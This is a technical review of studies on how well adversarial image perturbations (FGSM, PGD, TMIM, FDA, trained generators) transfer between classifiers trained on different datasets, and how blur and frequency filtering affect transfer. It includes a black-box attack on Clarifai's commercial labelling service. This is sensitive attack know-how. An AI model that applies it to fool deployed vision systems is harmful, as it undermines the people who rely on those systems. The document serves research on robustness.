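In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) built two 15-class datasets, A and B, by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones. Ten of these broader classes appear in both datasets but contain different ImageNet classes, so A and B share no photographs. For example, the birds in A are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, and those in B are house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. The design resembles the split of cat and dog breeds in the Delft thesis, except that each dataset also has five broad classes that the other lacks.

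The source was always a ResNet-50 and the target always a DenseNet-121, trained on A, on B or on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers used two targeted attacks. TMIM, the targeted momentum iterative method, takes small steps that raise the chosen class's probability at the source's output. The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) also uses the source's hidden layers. Small extra classifiers estimate the probability that a hidden layer's output came from an image of the chosen class, and the attack changes the pixels to raise those estimates at several layers at once. Both attacks took ten steps at ε = 16/255 in the study's main ImageNet tests. The table gives the percentages of attacked images that the target misclassified and that it put in the chosen class. The FDA version shown uses five hidden layers and the output.

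| Source data → target data | TMIM: any error | TMIM: chosen class | FDA: any error | FDA: chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 29.9 | 19.2 | 80.9 | 77.8 |
| B → A | 34.8 | 11.4 | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| B → B | 33.5 | 21.4 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| A → B | 37.8 | 11.7 | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| All ImageNet → A | 12.6 | 2.7 | 47.8 | 37.5 |
| All ImageNet → B | 16.4 | 3.3 | 48.8 | 36.3 |
| A → all ImageNet | 29.2 | 0.9 | 59.3 | 12.6 |
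| B → all ImageNet | 32.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 | 12.2 |

Under TMIM, training the source on the other 15-class dataset changed which classes the target's errors fell in more than it changed the number of errors. For a target trained on A, 64% of the errors fell in the chosen class when the source was also trained on A, and 33% when the source was trained on B. For a target trained on B, the shares were 64% with a source trained on B and 31% with one trained on A. Errors spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes would have put only 7% in the chosen class, so models trained on different datasets still responded to the perturbations in partly similar ways.

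The total error rate under TMIM was 4 to 5 points higher when the training data differed, although Inkawhich and colleagues had expected it to be lower. The rise may be due to chance, because they appear to have trained one network for each combination of design and dataset. As they expected, the error rate under FDA fell by 5 to 7 points, and its rate of success at producing the chosen class fell by 15 to 22 points.

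The source trained on all of ImageNet did worst against A and B under TMIM, even though its training set contained all of their training images. One likely reason is that the targets' classes were much broader, so confusing a jay with a magpie was an error for the source but not for them.

### No classes in common

In a follow-up, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) removed the shared labels as well. They formed 30 broad classes of five ImageNet classes each and made two tests, each with 15 broad classes for the source models to learn and the other 15 for the target models. Test 1 split related classes, such as house cats and big cats, between the source and target models. Test 2 gave all four groups of dogs to the source models and all the cats to the target models, so the two sets of classes had less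 in common.

To find links between the classes, the researchers gave the target model ordinary images from the source model's dataset and recorded its predictions. A target that wasn't trained on lizards has to assign them to one of its own classes, and these targets often classified them as snakes. The source's "lizard" class then served as a stand-in for "snake". The links were much the same for targets of different designs, which suggests that they came mainly from the data.

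The attacks again took ten steps, at ε = 16/255, and used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as the source. The target classified every image correctly before the attack. The table shows some of the results, as percentages averaged over six target designs. The first four rows come from Test 1 and the last two from Test 2.

| Source's class → chosen class | TMIM: any error | TMIM: chosen class | FDA: any error | FDA: chosen class |
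|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle → large vehicle | 26.3 | 6.2 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| Lizard → snake | 31.6 | 12.3 | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| Spider → beetle | 24.5 | 2.5 | 45.9 | 5.7 |
| Boat → large vehicle | 25.2 | 1.1 | 59.9 | 2.1 |
| Insect → spider | 28.2 | 7.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Spaniel → house cat | 26.0 | 5.1 | 59.7 | 22.5 |

A 65% success rate for a class that the source model never learned is strong evidence that the models use some of the same patterns. However, that rate came from an attack that uses hidden layers, and the attack that uses only the output succeeded 6% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations of hidden layers mostly fail on other networks. The FDA results don't conflict with this finding, because FDA changes the pixels and only measures the hidden layers.

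Success also varied with the starting image. Under FDA, the target model classified altered images of monkeys as snakes 84% of the time, but did so for altered images of clothing only 32% of the time.

Inkawhich and colleagues then used three ImageNet networks as the source for attacks on networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes such as barns and bookshops. TMIM caused errors on 53% to 64% of images, depending on the chosen class, and FDA on 76% to 95%. These rates are higher than in the smaller tests, even though a change from objects to scenes seems larger than a change from one set of animals to another. The targets had 365 classes to confuse instead of 15, which probably explains much of the rise. Neither setting included a comparison with noise, so it is unclear how many of TMIM's errors came from general damage to the image.

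In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues attacked the image-labelling service sold by the company Clarifai. They had no information about its training images or type of model, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They submitted 100 photographs, all of which Clarifai labelled acceptably, and then 400 altered versions. Clarifai gave wrong labels to most of the 200 untargeted ones.

Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the original subject to 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on an ensemble of four networks. It gave labels close to the chosen class to only 2% and 18%, respectively. In one success, it labelled a picture of a viaduct altered towards "window screen" as "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design". The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as unrelated or close.

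These attacks were iterative, and their perturbations were large, typically about 24/255 per pixel for VGG-16 and 31/255 for the ensemble. The test showed in 2016 that an attacker could fool a commercial system without knowing its training data. It couldn't show how much a difference in training data reduces transfer, because Clarifai's training set may have been very similar to ImageNet.

### Perturbations from a trained generator

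Most of the stronger results across different kinds of image come from generators, which are networks that take in an image and output an altered one. During training, a clipping step keeps the altered image within ε of the original, a fixed classifier processes it, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to increase the classifier's error. After training on tens of thousands of images, the generator can alter a new image in a single pass, without computing a gradient.

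This adds a third training set to the usual two. The fixed classifier, the generator and the target can each be trained on different images, and a claim of success "across domains" may refer to a change in only one of these training sets. The main experiments used the following combinations:

| Experiment | Source classifier's images | Generator's images | Target's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer, main results | ImageNet | Paintings or comics | ImageNet |
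| Naseer, medical source | Chest X-rays | Paintings, comics or X-rays | ImageNet |
| Zhang | ImageNet | ImageNet | Small photographs, house numbers, birds, cars, aircraft |
| Gonçalves | ImageNet | ImageNet | The same seven datasets as Zhang |

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* that generators trained on paintings or comics achieved fooling rates of about 99%. Both the source and target classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so only the generator's training images came from elsewhere. With perturbations limited to 10/255, the fooling rate was 99% between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are closely related models. Generators trained against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 much less often, at 48% with paintings, 58% with comics and 53% with ImageNet photographs. Replacing photographs with paintings or comics therefore made little difference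 here.

The harder test replaced the source classifier with ChexNet, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The targets were ordinary ImageNet networks, and the attacked images were ImageNet photographs. The fooling rates at a limit of 10/255 were, in per cent:

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
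| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |

When both the source classifier and the generator were trained only on X-rays, the perturbations beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by less than 4 points on the other two networks. DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three to fool, even though ChexNet has the same design. VGG-19 was the easiest to fool and the most sensitive to noise.

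The comparison with noise may overstate the generators' advantage. Gaussian noise kept within a limit changes most pixels by much less than that limit, whereas training encourages a generator to use all of it. A stricter control would have changed every pixel by the full 10/255, with random signs. ImageNet may also have influenced the results through ChexNet, because medical networks often start from ImageNet weights. If ChexNet did, its source gradients reflected training on ImageNet as well as on X-rays.

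Generators fooled the target much less often when the source classifier came from a different image domain. With comics as the generator's images, VGG-19 as the target and a perturbation limit of 10/255, the fooling rate was 88.8% for a generator trained against an ImageNet ResNet-152 and 48.5% for one trained against ChexNet. The two source networks also differ in design, so their training images alone don't explain the 40-point drop. The drop was almost the same when the generator's images were paintings (from 85.9% to 47.1%).

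Naseer and colleagues also divided ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained networks from scratch on each. This is a better design for measuring the effect of different classes because it avoids shared pretraining. But they used it to compare two ways of training the generator, and published the results only as a graph.

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained both the source classifier and the generator on ImageNet, then attacked networks trained on seven other datasets. The generator learns to disturb the output of one of the source classifier's middle layers rather than its final output. They reasoned that middle layers respond to general patterns, whereas the final layer is tied to the source's classes.

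They compared the generator with PGD, which ran for 100 steps with the same limit of 10/255. The table gives the accuracy (%) of four targets, with VGG-16 as the source. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain small photographs of animals and objects, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| Target's dataset | No attack | PGD | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 48.0 | 20.8 |
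| STL-10 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| SVHN | 96.0 | 94.7 | 88.0 |

PGD examples made on an ImageNet network lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 14 points but barely affected the house-number network. The best generator lowered accuracy by 41 points on the CIFAR-10 network and 8 points on the house-number network. On networks that distinguish species of bird, models of car and types of aircraft, average accuracy was 90.9% without an attack, 84.3% under PGD and 40.7% under the best generator made with VGG-16. Such specialized networks often start from ImageNet weights, which could make them easier to attack from an ImageNet source than one would expect from their training images.

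Targeted attacks between datasets are much weaker. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) argued that earlier successes had depended on leaked data, because the attackers trained their generators against classifiers that had learned from the supposedly unknown dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a generator only on ImageNet and gave it one example image of the class they wanted the target network to predict. At ε = 16/255, networks trained on birds, aircraft or cars predicted that class 5% to 21% of the time, which is far above chance with 100 to 200 classes.

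The results on datasets with ten classes were less convincing. The rate was 9% to 13% on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%, and 6% to 7% on STL-10. Only the rate on SVHN, 16% to 19%, was clearly above chance. CGNC, one of the older methods, scored almost exactly at chance on several of the datasets once it had no access to the target's data, which supports the argument about leakage.

### What a single FGSM step could do

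These generator results don't show that FGSM would transfer as well. A generator is trained to produce patterns that work on thousands of images, so details that matter for only one image tend to cancel out. FGSM uses the gradient at a single image, which includes details peculiar to that image and to the source model's training run.

Naseer and colleagues compared FGSM with a generator trained on paintings, using classifiers that had all learned from ImageNet. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, FGSM images made on Inception-v3 fooled three other ordinary networks 30% to 36% of the time. The generator, trained against the same Inception-v3, fooled them 99% to 100% of the time. If the two methods differ this much when the classifiers share a training dataset, a generator's success across datasets is a poor guide to FGSM's.

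Transfer also depends on which layers an attack uses. Gonçalves and colleagues credit Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) with the observation that networks for different domains and tasks show similar activity in their middle layers. FGSM doesn't exploit this similarity directly, because its gradient comes from the loss at the output. Using the output layer can reduce transfer. In the Inkawhich experiments with an all-ImageNet source and a 15-class target, FDA caused errors on 58% to 59% of images when it used five hidden layers alone, and on 48% to 49% when it also used the output layer. Between datasets A and B, whose tasks were equally coarse, adding the output layer helped slightly.

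The iterative baselines, TMIM and PGD, are closer to FGSM because they also use the model's output. FGSM might still lower the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than the 14 points PGD did, since Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step attacks transferred better than plain iterative ones between ImageNet networks. It might also lower it by less, because training on different data could weaken gradient alignment at the original image more than it weakens the other ways a perturbation can cause an error.

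Single-step targeted attacks work poorly even without a change of dataset. Liu and colleagues found that most targeted one-step images failed to produce the chosen class on the network used to make them, however large the perturbation. All the images that one gradient can reach lie on a single line, so a longer step can't produce a class that never appears on that line. Liu and colleagues mapped a plane containing such a line around the anemone fish image, and each of the five networks gave only 9 to 21 of its 1,000 possible labels there.

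The two tests with no shared classes would suit FGSM well. Both sets of images come from ImageNet, so they have the same general quality. A researcher could replace the ten-step attacks with one untargeted step and add random-sign noise of the same size.

### Does dataset similarity predict transfer?

Inkawhich and colleagues judged the two datasets in Test 2 to be less similar in concept than those in Test 1, and found that attacks were generally less successful in Test 2. Averages of their published results, covering 11 pairs of classes in Test 1 and ten in Test 2, show that the difference between the tests depends on the attack. FDA's average error rate fell from 63.5% in Test 1 to 54.5% in Test 2, and its chosen-class rate fell from 32.5% to 21.1%. TMIM, an output-based attack, had an average error rate of 27.1% in both tests, but its chosen-class rate fell from 7.3% to 5.2%.

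Their measure of links between individual classes didn't reliably predict success either. All 11 pairs in Test 1 were strongly linked, meaning that the target model often assigned the chosen class to clean images of the source model's class. Yet FDA's chosen-class rate ranged from 2% to 69%. A target model can mistake boats for large vehicles because of their overall shape, which a small perturbation can't give to an image of a monkey.

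Researchers can also compute the similarity of whole datasets. The simplest measure is class overlap, the number of classes the two datasets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Datasets A and B share 10 of 20 classes, which gives 0.5. ImageNet and Places365 share about 10 of about 1,355, which gives 0.007. Test 1 and Test 2 both score 0, so class overlap doesn't distinguish the pairing of house cats with big cats from the pairing of spaniels with house cats.

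The Fréchet distance compares the images instead of the class names. A fixed network turns every image into a list of features, and a bell curve summarizes each dataset's features by their average and spread. With a single feature, the squared distance between two datasets is

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then d² = 1 + 1 = 2. Researchers usually report this squared value and call it the distance. With many features, the averages become lists and the spreads become covariance matrices, Σ, which also record how features vary together:

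d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula does not use labels. It also depends on the network that supplies the features, and that network may make little use of the fragile patterns that FGSM exploits.

An optimal-transport dataset distance takes labels into account. It pairs each image in one dataset with an image in the other so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. The distance between two paired images combines the distance between their features and the distance between their classes. The distance between two classes is itself an optimal-transport distance between their images, so the classes need not have the same names.

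Suppose that each image has one feature. In the first dataset, two cats have the value 0 and two dogs have the value 4. The second dataset has the same four images, but with the labels mixed up so that each class contains one 0 and one 4. The Fréchet distance between the datasets is zero because the images are identical, but the optimal-transport distance is positive because it also compares the classes. Turning the class {0, 0} into {0, 4} means moving half of it by 4, which gives an average squared distance of ½ × 4² = 8, and the same is true of {4, 4}. Even if every image is matched with an identical one, the difference between their classes adds 8 to the squared distance for each pair. A model trained on the second dataset would have nothing consistent to learn, so the optimal-transport distance reflects a difference that matters for transfer.

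The experiments with different classes and domains compared datasets by shared labels, broad descriptions of the images or simple image statistics, and did not test whether either of these distances predicts transfer. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they compared average brightness and contrast. The standard deviation of pixel values is about twice as large in ImageNet as in SVHN. To imitate other datasets, Zhang and colleagues randomly varied brightness and contrast while training a version of their generator, which lowered average accuracy on the four small-image datasets by a further 1.6 to 3.9 points. Part of the drop in transfer between datasets may therefore come from these basic differences, which a Fréchet distance could detect.

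Zhang and colleagues' PGD results fit less well with a simple effect of similarity. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet and are larger than CIFAR-10's images, so attacks from an ImageNet source should work better on STL-10. Averaged over four ImageNet sources, however, PGD lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 3 on STL-10. Each dataset had a single target network, and the paper did not report direct attacks on either one, so the STL-10 network may simply have been harder to fool.

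All three of these measures are symmetric, so none can predict a difference between directions by itself. Transfer between the 15-class dataset A and all of ImageNet differed greatly by direction. With the same source and target architectures in both directions, TMIM caused errors on 12.6% of images when the source model was trained on all of ImageNet and on 29.2% when it was trained on A. The target model predicted the attacker's chosen class more often in the first direction, on 2.7% of images compared with 0.9%. The number of classes probably accounts for much of the difference, since a target model with 1,000 classes has more wrong classes it could predict, which makes an error more likely and the chosen class less likely.

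A distance could still be useful in combination with other information. Suppose that the success rate from dataset A to dataset B follows

T(A → B) = s_A + v_B − c · d(A, B)

where s_A describes how good models trained on A are as sources, v_B how easy models trained on B are to fool, and c how much each unit of distance costs. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

T(A → B) − T(B → A) = (s_A − s_B) + (v_B − v_A)

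and the distance disappears. Only the qualities of the two datasets as sources and targets can produce a difference between directions. Ten training sets give 90 ordered pairs, enough to estimate these qualities and then see whether c is clearly above zero. A researcher who plotted transfer against distance without them might find a strong relationship only because the most distant datasets happened to produce the most robust models.

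## What blur does to transfer

Blur can make two training sets differ without changing their classes or subjects. Researchers have applied blur in three places, and a result for one need not hold for the others.

- An experimenter can blur the training photographs and then use the trained network as it is, with nothing filtering the images it later receives.
- An experimenter can fix a blur step in front of a network, so that every image passes through the blur before it reaches the first layer.
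- An experimenter can leave both networks alone and blur the finished adversarial image on its way to the target.

If B is the blur, x the original image and δ the perturbation, a target model with a blur step receives B(x + δ) = Bx + Bδ. Blurring the finished adversarial image gives an ordinary target the same input. For a source model, a blur step is not equivalent to blurring the finished image, because the step changes the gradient whose signs FGSM uses. Training on blurred photographs differs from both because the network still receives the full perturbation.

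### What a blur removes

A Gaussian blur weights the pixels in its average by a bell curve, whose standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the blur. Applied to a pattern of regular stripes with a spatial frequency of f cycles per pixel, the blur leaves the stripes in place and multiplies their contrast by

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The table gives the contrast that remains at three strengths.

| Stripes repeat every | f, cycles per pixel | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
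|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.1 | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2 pixels | 0.5 | 29% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Stripes that repeat every two pixels are the finest that a row of pixels can hold. (The formula describes an ideal blur. Software often samples the bell curve only at whole pixels, which lets through more of the finest detail, for instance 1.4% instead of 0.7% at σ = 1.)

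Because σ is measured in pixels, the same σ removes much more detail from a small image than from a large one. A blur of σ = 1 on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image removes as much detail from the object as a blur of σ = 7 on a 224-pixel version of the image.

Blur weakens a perturbation in the same way it weakens the photograph. If the perturbation's power is spread evenly over all frequencies, a blur of σ = 1 reduces its root-mean-square size to about 28%, so a change of 8/255 per pixel shrinks to a typical 2.3/255.

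### The gradient of a model behind a blur

Suppose that a network f sits behind a blur, so that the whole model computes f(Bx). Let g be the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the blurred image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original image is

∇ₓ J = Bᵀg

The matrix Bᵀ passes each slope back to the pixels that contributed to that point of the blurred image. A Gaussian blur is symmetric, so Bᵀ is the same blur as B away from the image's edges. The gradient of the whole model is therefore a blurred copy of g. At σ = 1, patterns at 0.5 cycles per pixel shrink to 0.7% of their strength, while broad patterns barely weaken. Brightening one pixel has nearly the same effect on the blurred image as brightening its neighbour, so the two pixels must have similar slopes.

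FGSM then keeps only the signs of the slopes, which adds some fine detail. Suppose the slopes along a row of pixels follow a sine wave that repeats every 16 pixels. Taking the signs turns this wave into alternating blocks of eight pixels at +ε and eight at −ε. About 82% of the power in the blocks is at the frequency of the original wave. The abrupt edges between the blocks put the other 18% at three, five and seven times that frequency, where the gradient had no power.

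Even so, the blur clearly makes neighbouring pixels of the perturbation more likely to share a sign. If the values of g were independent from pixel to pixel and normally distributed, neighbouring FGSM signs would agree half the time without blur and 78% of the time with a blur of σ = 1 in front of the network.

But g itself can change when the network trains behind the blur. If a pattern keeps 29% of its contrast, the network can still produce the same score by giving it a weight 3.4 times as large. The blur then shrinks that larger slope to its old size, so the model's gradient is the same as it would have been without the blur. A network could plausibly compensate this way for a mild blur, but not for one that reduces a pattern to less than the rounding error of the pixel values.

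### Predictions for sharp and blurred models

A simplified calculation shows how blur should affect transfer. Suppose that a sharp model's gradient has a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, each of length 1, and that a blur in front of a model removes the high-frequency part and leaves the low-frequency part unchanged. Suppose also that the low-frequency parts of any two models have a cosine of 0.10. The table gives the rise in the target's loss for a step of length 1 along the source's gradient, depending on how well the high-frequency parts agree.

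| Source → target | High parts' cosine 0.10 | High parts' cosine 0.05 | High parts' cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp → sharp | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| Sharp → blurred | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Blurred → sharp | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Blurred → blurred | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A sharp source transfers poorly to a blurred target because it puts half of its squared budget into high frequencies, which the target's blur discards. A blurred source puts its whole budget into low frequencies, which a sharp target also responds to. Because the sharp target has the longer gradient, the attack from blurred to sharp gains 41% more than the reverse.

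In this calculation, a blurred source can transfer better or worse than a sharp one to a sharp target. With these numbers, it transfers better if the high-frequency parts agree less than 41% as well as the low-frequency parts do. In that case, an attacker would do better to ignore fine detail, because most of the source's fine detail is specific to the source.

These gains are for an L2 step. If the gradient values follow a normal distribution, FGSM gains have the same ratios, because the fine detail that the sign function adds is then unrelated to the target's gradient. The calculation also assumes that blur leaves the low-frequency parts of the gradient unchanged, but a network trained without fine detail may learn to use the remaining patterns differently.

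### Networks trained on filtered images

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this calculation in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They trained some networks on low-pass filtered images, which keep only low frequencies, and others on high-pass filtered images, which keep only high ones. They then tested transfer between these networks and one trained on unfiltered images.

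The filter has a sharper cut-off than a Gaussian blur. It converts the image into its frequency components, deletes every component outside a central 2i × 2i square, and converts the rest back into pixels. On a 32-pixel image, i = 6 keeps 144 of the 1,024 components and removes patterns finer than about 0.19 cycles per pixel along a row. Lowering i strengthens this low-pass filter, while raising i strengthens the high-pass version, which deletes the components inside the square.

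The experiments used three datasets, each with a different network design: CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, the SVHN house numbers with a VGG-style network, and a small version of ImageNet with a MobileNetV2. The small ImageNet had ten broad classes with 3,000 training images each. The attack was DIM, not FGSM. DIM is an iterative method that randomly resizes and pads the image at most steps so that the perturbation overfits the source model less. It ran for 40 steps at ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

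Bernhard and colleagues also left the filter in front of each filtered network during the tests, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of training on filtered images from the effect of filtering at test time.

Adversarial examples transferred less between the regular network and the filtered one as the low-pass filter got stronger. This happened in both directions and on all three datasets, though the study published the rates only as curves. Differences in clean accuracy do not explain the decline. Strong filtering made the CIFAR-10 networks less accurate, which should have led them to make more errors on the attacked images. When the examples came from the filtered networks, the target was always the same regular network, so its clean accuracy did not vary.

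Bernhard and colleagues concluded that the regular and low-frequency tasks mostly share robust features, since both networks classify well but adversarial examples made on one do not easily fool the other. The filter is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result, because it removes the high-frequency part of any perturbation made on the regular network. This should weaken attacks on a filtered target whatever features the two networks share. The decline in transfer from the filtered network to the regular one is more informative. In the simplified calculation, a filtered source does worse than a regular one only if the high-frequency parts of perturbations from separate networks agree fairly well, or if filtering has changed what the network learns from low frequencies. Testing a regular network with the same filter placed in front of it, without retraining, would have helped to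 separate these possibilities.

On CIFAR-10, as expected, the perturbations made on the regular network were spread quite evenly over all frequencies, and those made on the network with i = 6 were mostly at low frequencies. But for ordinary ImageNet networks, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that perturbation power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest, with both FGSM and PGD. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Shao and colleagues added up the power in rings around the lowest frequency. A larger ring contains more components, so even a perfectly even spectrum would give a rising curve.

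### The high-pass asymmetry

With high-pass filtering, transfer depended on the direction of the attack. Attacks made on the regular network succeeded against high-pass networks however strong the filter was. Under these attacks, the high-pass networks' accuracy was about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on the small ImageNet. Attacks made on a high-pass network became less successful against the regular network as the filter grew stronger.

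On the small ImageNet, perturbations from networks trained on high-pass filtered images already transferred poorly to regular networks at i = 5. At that setting the filter removes a 10 × 10 square from the image's 224 × 224 frequency components, or 0.2% of them. The removed components hold the image's broadest shapes and shading.

Bernhard and colleagues took this as evidence that a perturbation must cover a wide part of the spectrum to be effective. The size of the target's gradient may also matter. Photographs contain far less power at high frequencies than at low ones, so a network that receives only high frequencies must respond strongly to faint patterns. A perturbation of ordinary size is large compared with those patterns and could easily overwhelm them. A regular network can still use strong low-frequency patterns when a perturbation disrupts only fine detail.

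The study also did not include a control testing the high-pass networks on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, which might have caused many of the same errors. Accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing, and high-pass filtering made the SVHN networks in particular less accurate on clean images.

A preference for low frequencies seems to make a network harder to fool directly only on some datasets. Bernhard and colleagues trained further networks with a penalty for giving different scores to a sharp image and its low-pass copy. Under direct PGD at ε = 0.03, the best of these was 41% accurate on SVHN, but none got above 0% on CIFAR-10 or the small ImageNet. SVHN's house numbers can be read from their broad shapes, and the regular SVHN network was already insensitive to high-frequency noise. On such a dataset, transfer to a blurred target may fall partly because the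 target has become more robust to any attack.

### Keeping only the low frequencies of the perturbation

An experimenter can also remove high frequencies from the perturbation without changing the networks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker did this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), using 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16/255. They split each perturbation into frequency components with a cosine transform and kept only the lowest 128 × 128 of its 299 × 299 components, or 18%. They applied this filter while computing the gradient and again to the finished perturbation, which also removed the high frequencies that the sign function puts back.

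Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, but they also ran it for a single step. Momentum has no earlier direction to carry forward at the first step, so the unmasked version amounts to FGSM. The table gives success rates for the single-step attack in per cent, with the unmasked version before the slash and the masked version after it. The targets include NASNet, an ordinary network, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which they tested both alone and behind a median filter.

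| Source | NASNet | Adversarially trained network | Same network behind a median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 21 / 17 | 6.9 / 14 | 11 / 14 |
| Three ordinary networks | 33 / 28 | 12 / 21 | 16 / 21 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 13 / 22 | 6.3 / 22 | 12 / 22 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 22 / 30 | 5.9 / 30 | 17 / 29 |

Between ordinary networks, discarding 82% of the frequency components lowered the success rate by only 4 to 5 percentage points. The high frequencies therefore contributed little to transfer relative to their share of the spectrum. Against the adversarially trained target, the low-frequency version was about twice as successful as the full-spectrum version when it came from ordinary networks, and three to five times as successful when it came from adversarially trained ones. Sharma and colleagues argue that adversarial training had protected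 these networks mainly against high-frequency perturbations.

Placing a median filter in front of the target raised the success rate of ordinary FGSM from between 5.9% and 12% to between 11% and 17%, although smoothing might be expected to weaken the attack. The rise may be due to the fact that a median filter does not average. In a flat area of the picture, FGSM leaves some pixels ε too bright and the rest ε too dark. The median of a small neighbourhood is whichever value is more common there, so the filter merges fine speckle into larger patches that are still ε too bright or too dark. This would turn high-frequency perturbations into the low-frequency kind to which this network was vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a Gaussian blur would behave differently because it averages.

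An earlier attack favoured smooth perturbations without forbidding fine detail. Zhou, Hou and colleagues argued in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) that a convolutional network's filters average neighbouring pixels and so smooth away high-frequency perturbations layer by layer. They added a term to an iterative attack to favour perturbations that changed neighbouring pixels in similar ways. With Inception v3 as the source and a perturbation size of 16, this term alone improved transfer to all four adversarially trained networks they tested. Among ordinary networks, it improved transfer to ResNet-v2 but slightly worsened transfer to Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

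Neither result necessarily holds for small images. Sharma and colleagues found no such advantage on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. Their low-frequency perturbations were also visible at ε = 16/255, while ordinary ones of the same size were not, so perturbations with the same ε can differ in visibility.

### Source models that prefer low frequencies

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) used FGSM on source models that differed in their sensitivity to fine detail. They were studying simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. They started with the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 image encoders from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, and trained both further on CIFAR-10.

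To strengthen the bias, Chang and colleagues replaced the networks' activation function with a smoother one. The parameter β controls the smoothness; β = 1 gives the usual function, and lower values make it smoother. Sensitivity to high frequencies was about a third lower at β = 0.7 than at β = 1 in both networks. Sensitivity to low frequencies hardly changed in the ResNet-50 and fell by 6% in the ResNet-101.

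They made 5,000 adversarial images on each version of one network and tested them on the usual version of the other. Both attacks used ε = 0.03. The table gives the target's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Source's β | ResNet-50 → ResNet-101, FGSM | ResNet-50 → ResNet-101, PGD | ResNet-101 → ResNet-50, FGSM | ResNet-101 → ResNet-50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.87 | 55.30 | 55.87 | 53.85 |
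| 0.9 | 61.11 | 54.80 | 56.79 | 54.43 |
| 0.8 | 61.24 | 54.36 | 55.69 | 52.95 |
| 0.7 | 60.61 | 53.54 | 54.99 | 52.75 |

Adversarial examples made on the source with the smoothest activation transferred best in every column, but the gains over β = 1 were only 0.9 to 1.3 points for FGSM and 1.1 to 1.8 for PGD. With 5,000 images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Comparisons on the same images would be somewhat more precise, but differences between training runs would add uncertainty. At β = 0.9, adversarial examples made on the ResNet-101 transferred slightly worse than at β = 1. Chang and colleagues suggest that this source had become more robust, which may have made its adversarial examples less transferable.

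There was also little room for transfer to improve. FGSM run directly on the ResNet-50 left it with 53.90% accuracy, barely below the 55.87% it had on adversarial images made on the ordinary ResNet-101. The networks' shared CLIP pretraining may explain the strong transfer.

The simplified calculation shows how Chang and colleagues' results can be reconciled with the finding that low-pass filtered sources transfer worse, which they seem to contradict. If the low-frequency parts of two gradients have a cosine of 0.10 and the high-frequency parts a cosine of 0.05, a sharp source gains 0.106 on a sharp target. A source whose high-frequency part is a third shorter gains 0.111, because less of its perturbation budget goes to the part that agrees less well. A source with no high-frequency part gains only 0.100, because it also loses the high-frequency agreement. A mild preference for low frequencies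 can therefore improve a source, while a strong filter makes it worse. The small loss that Sharma and colleagues found between ordinary networks is also consistent with this explanation.

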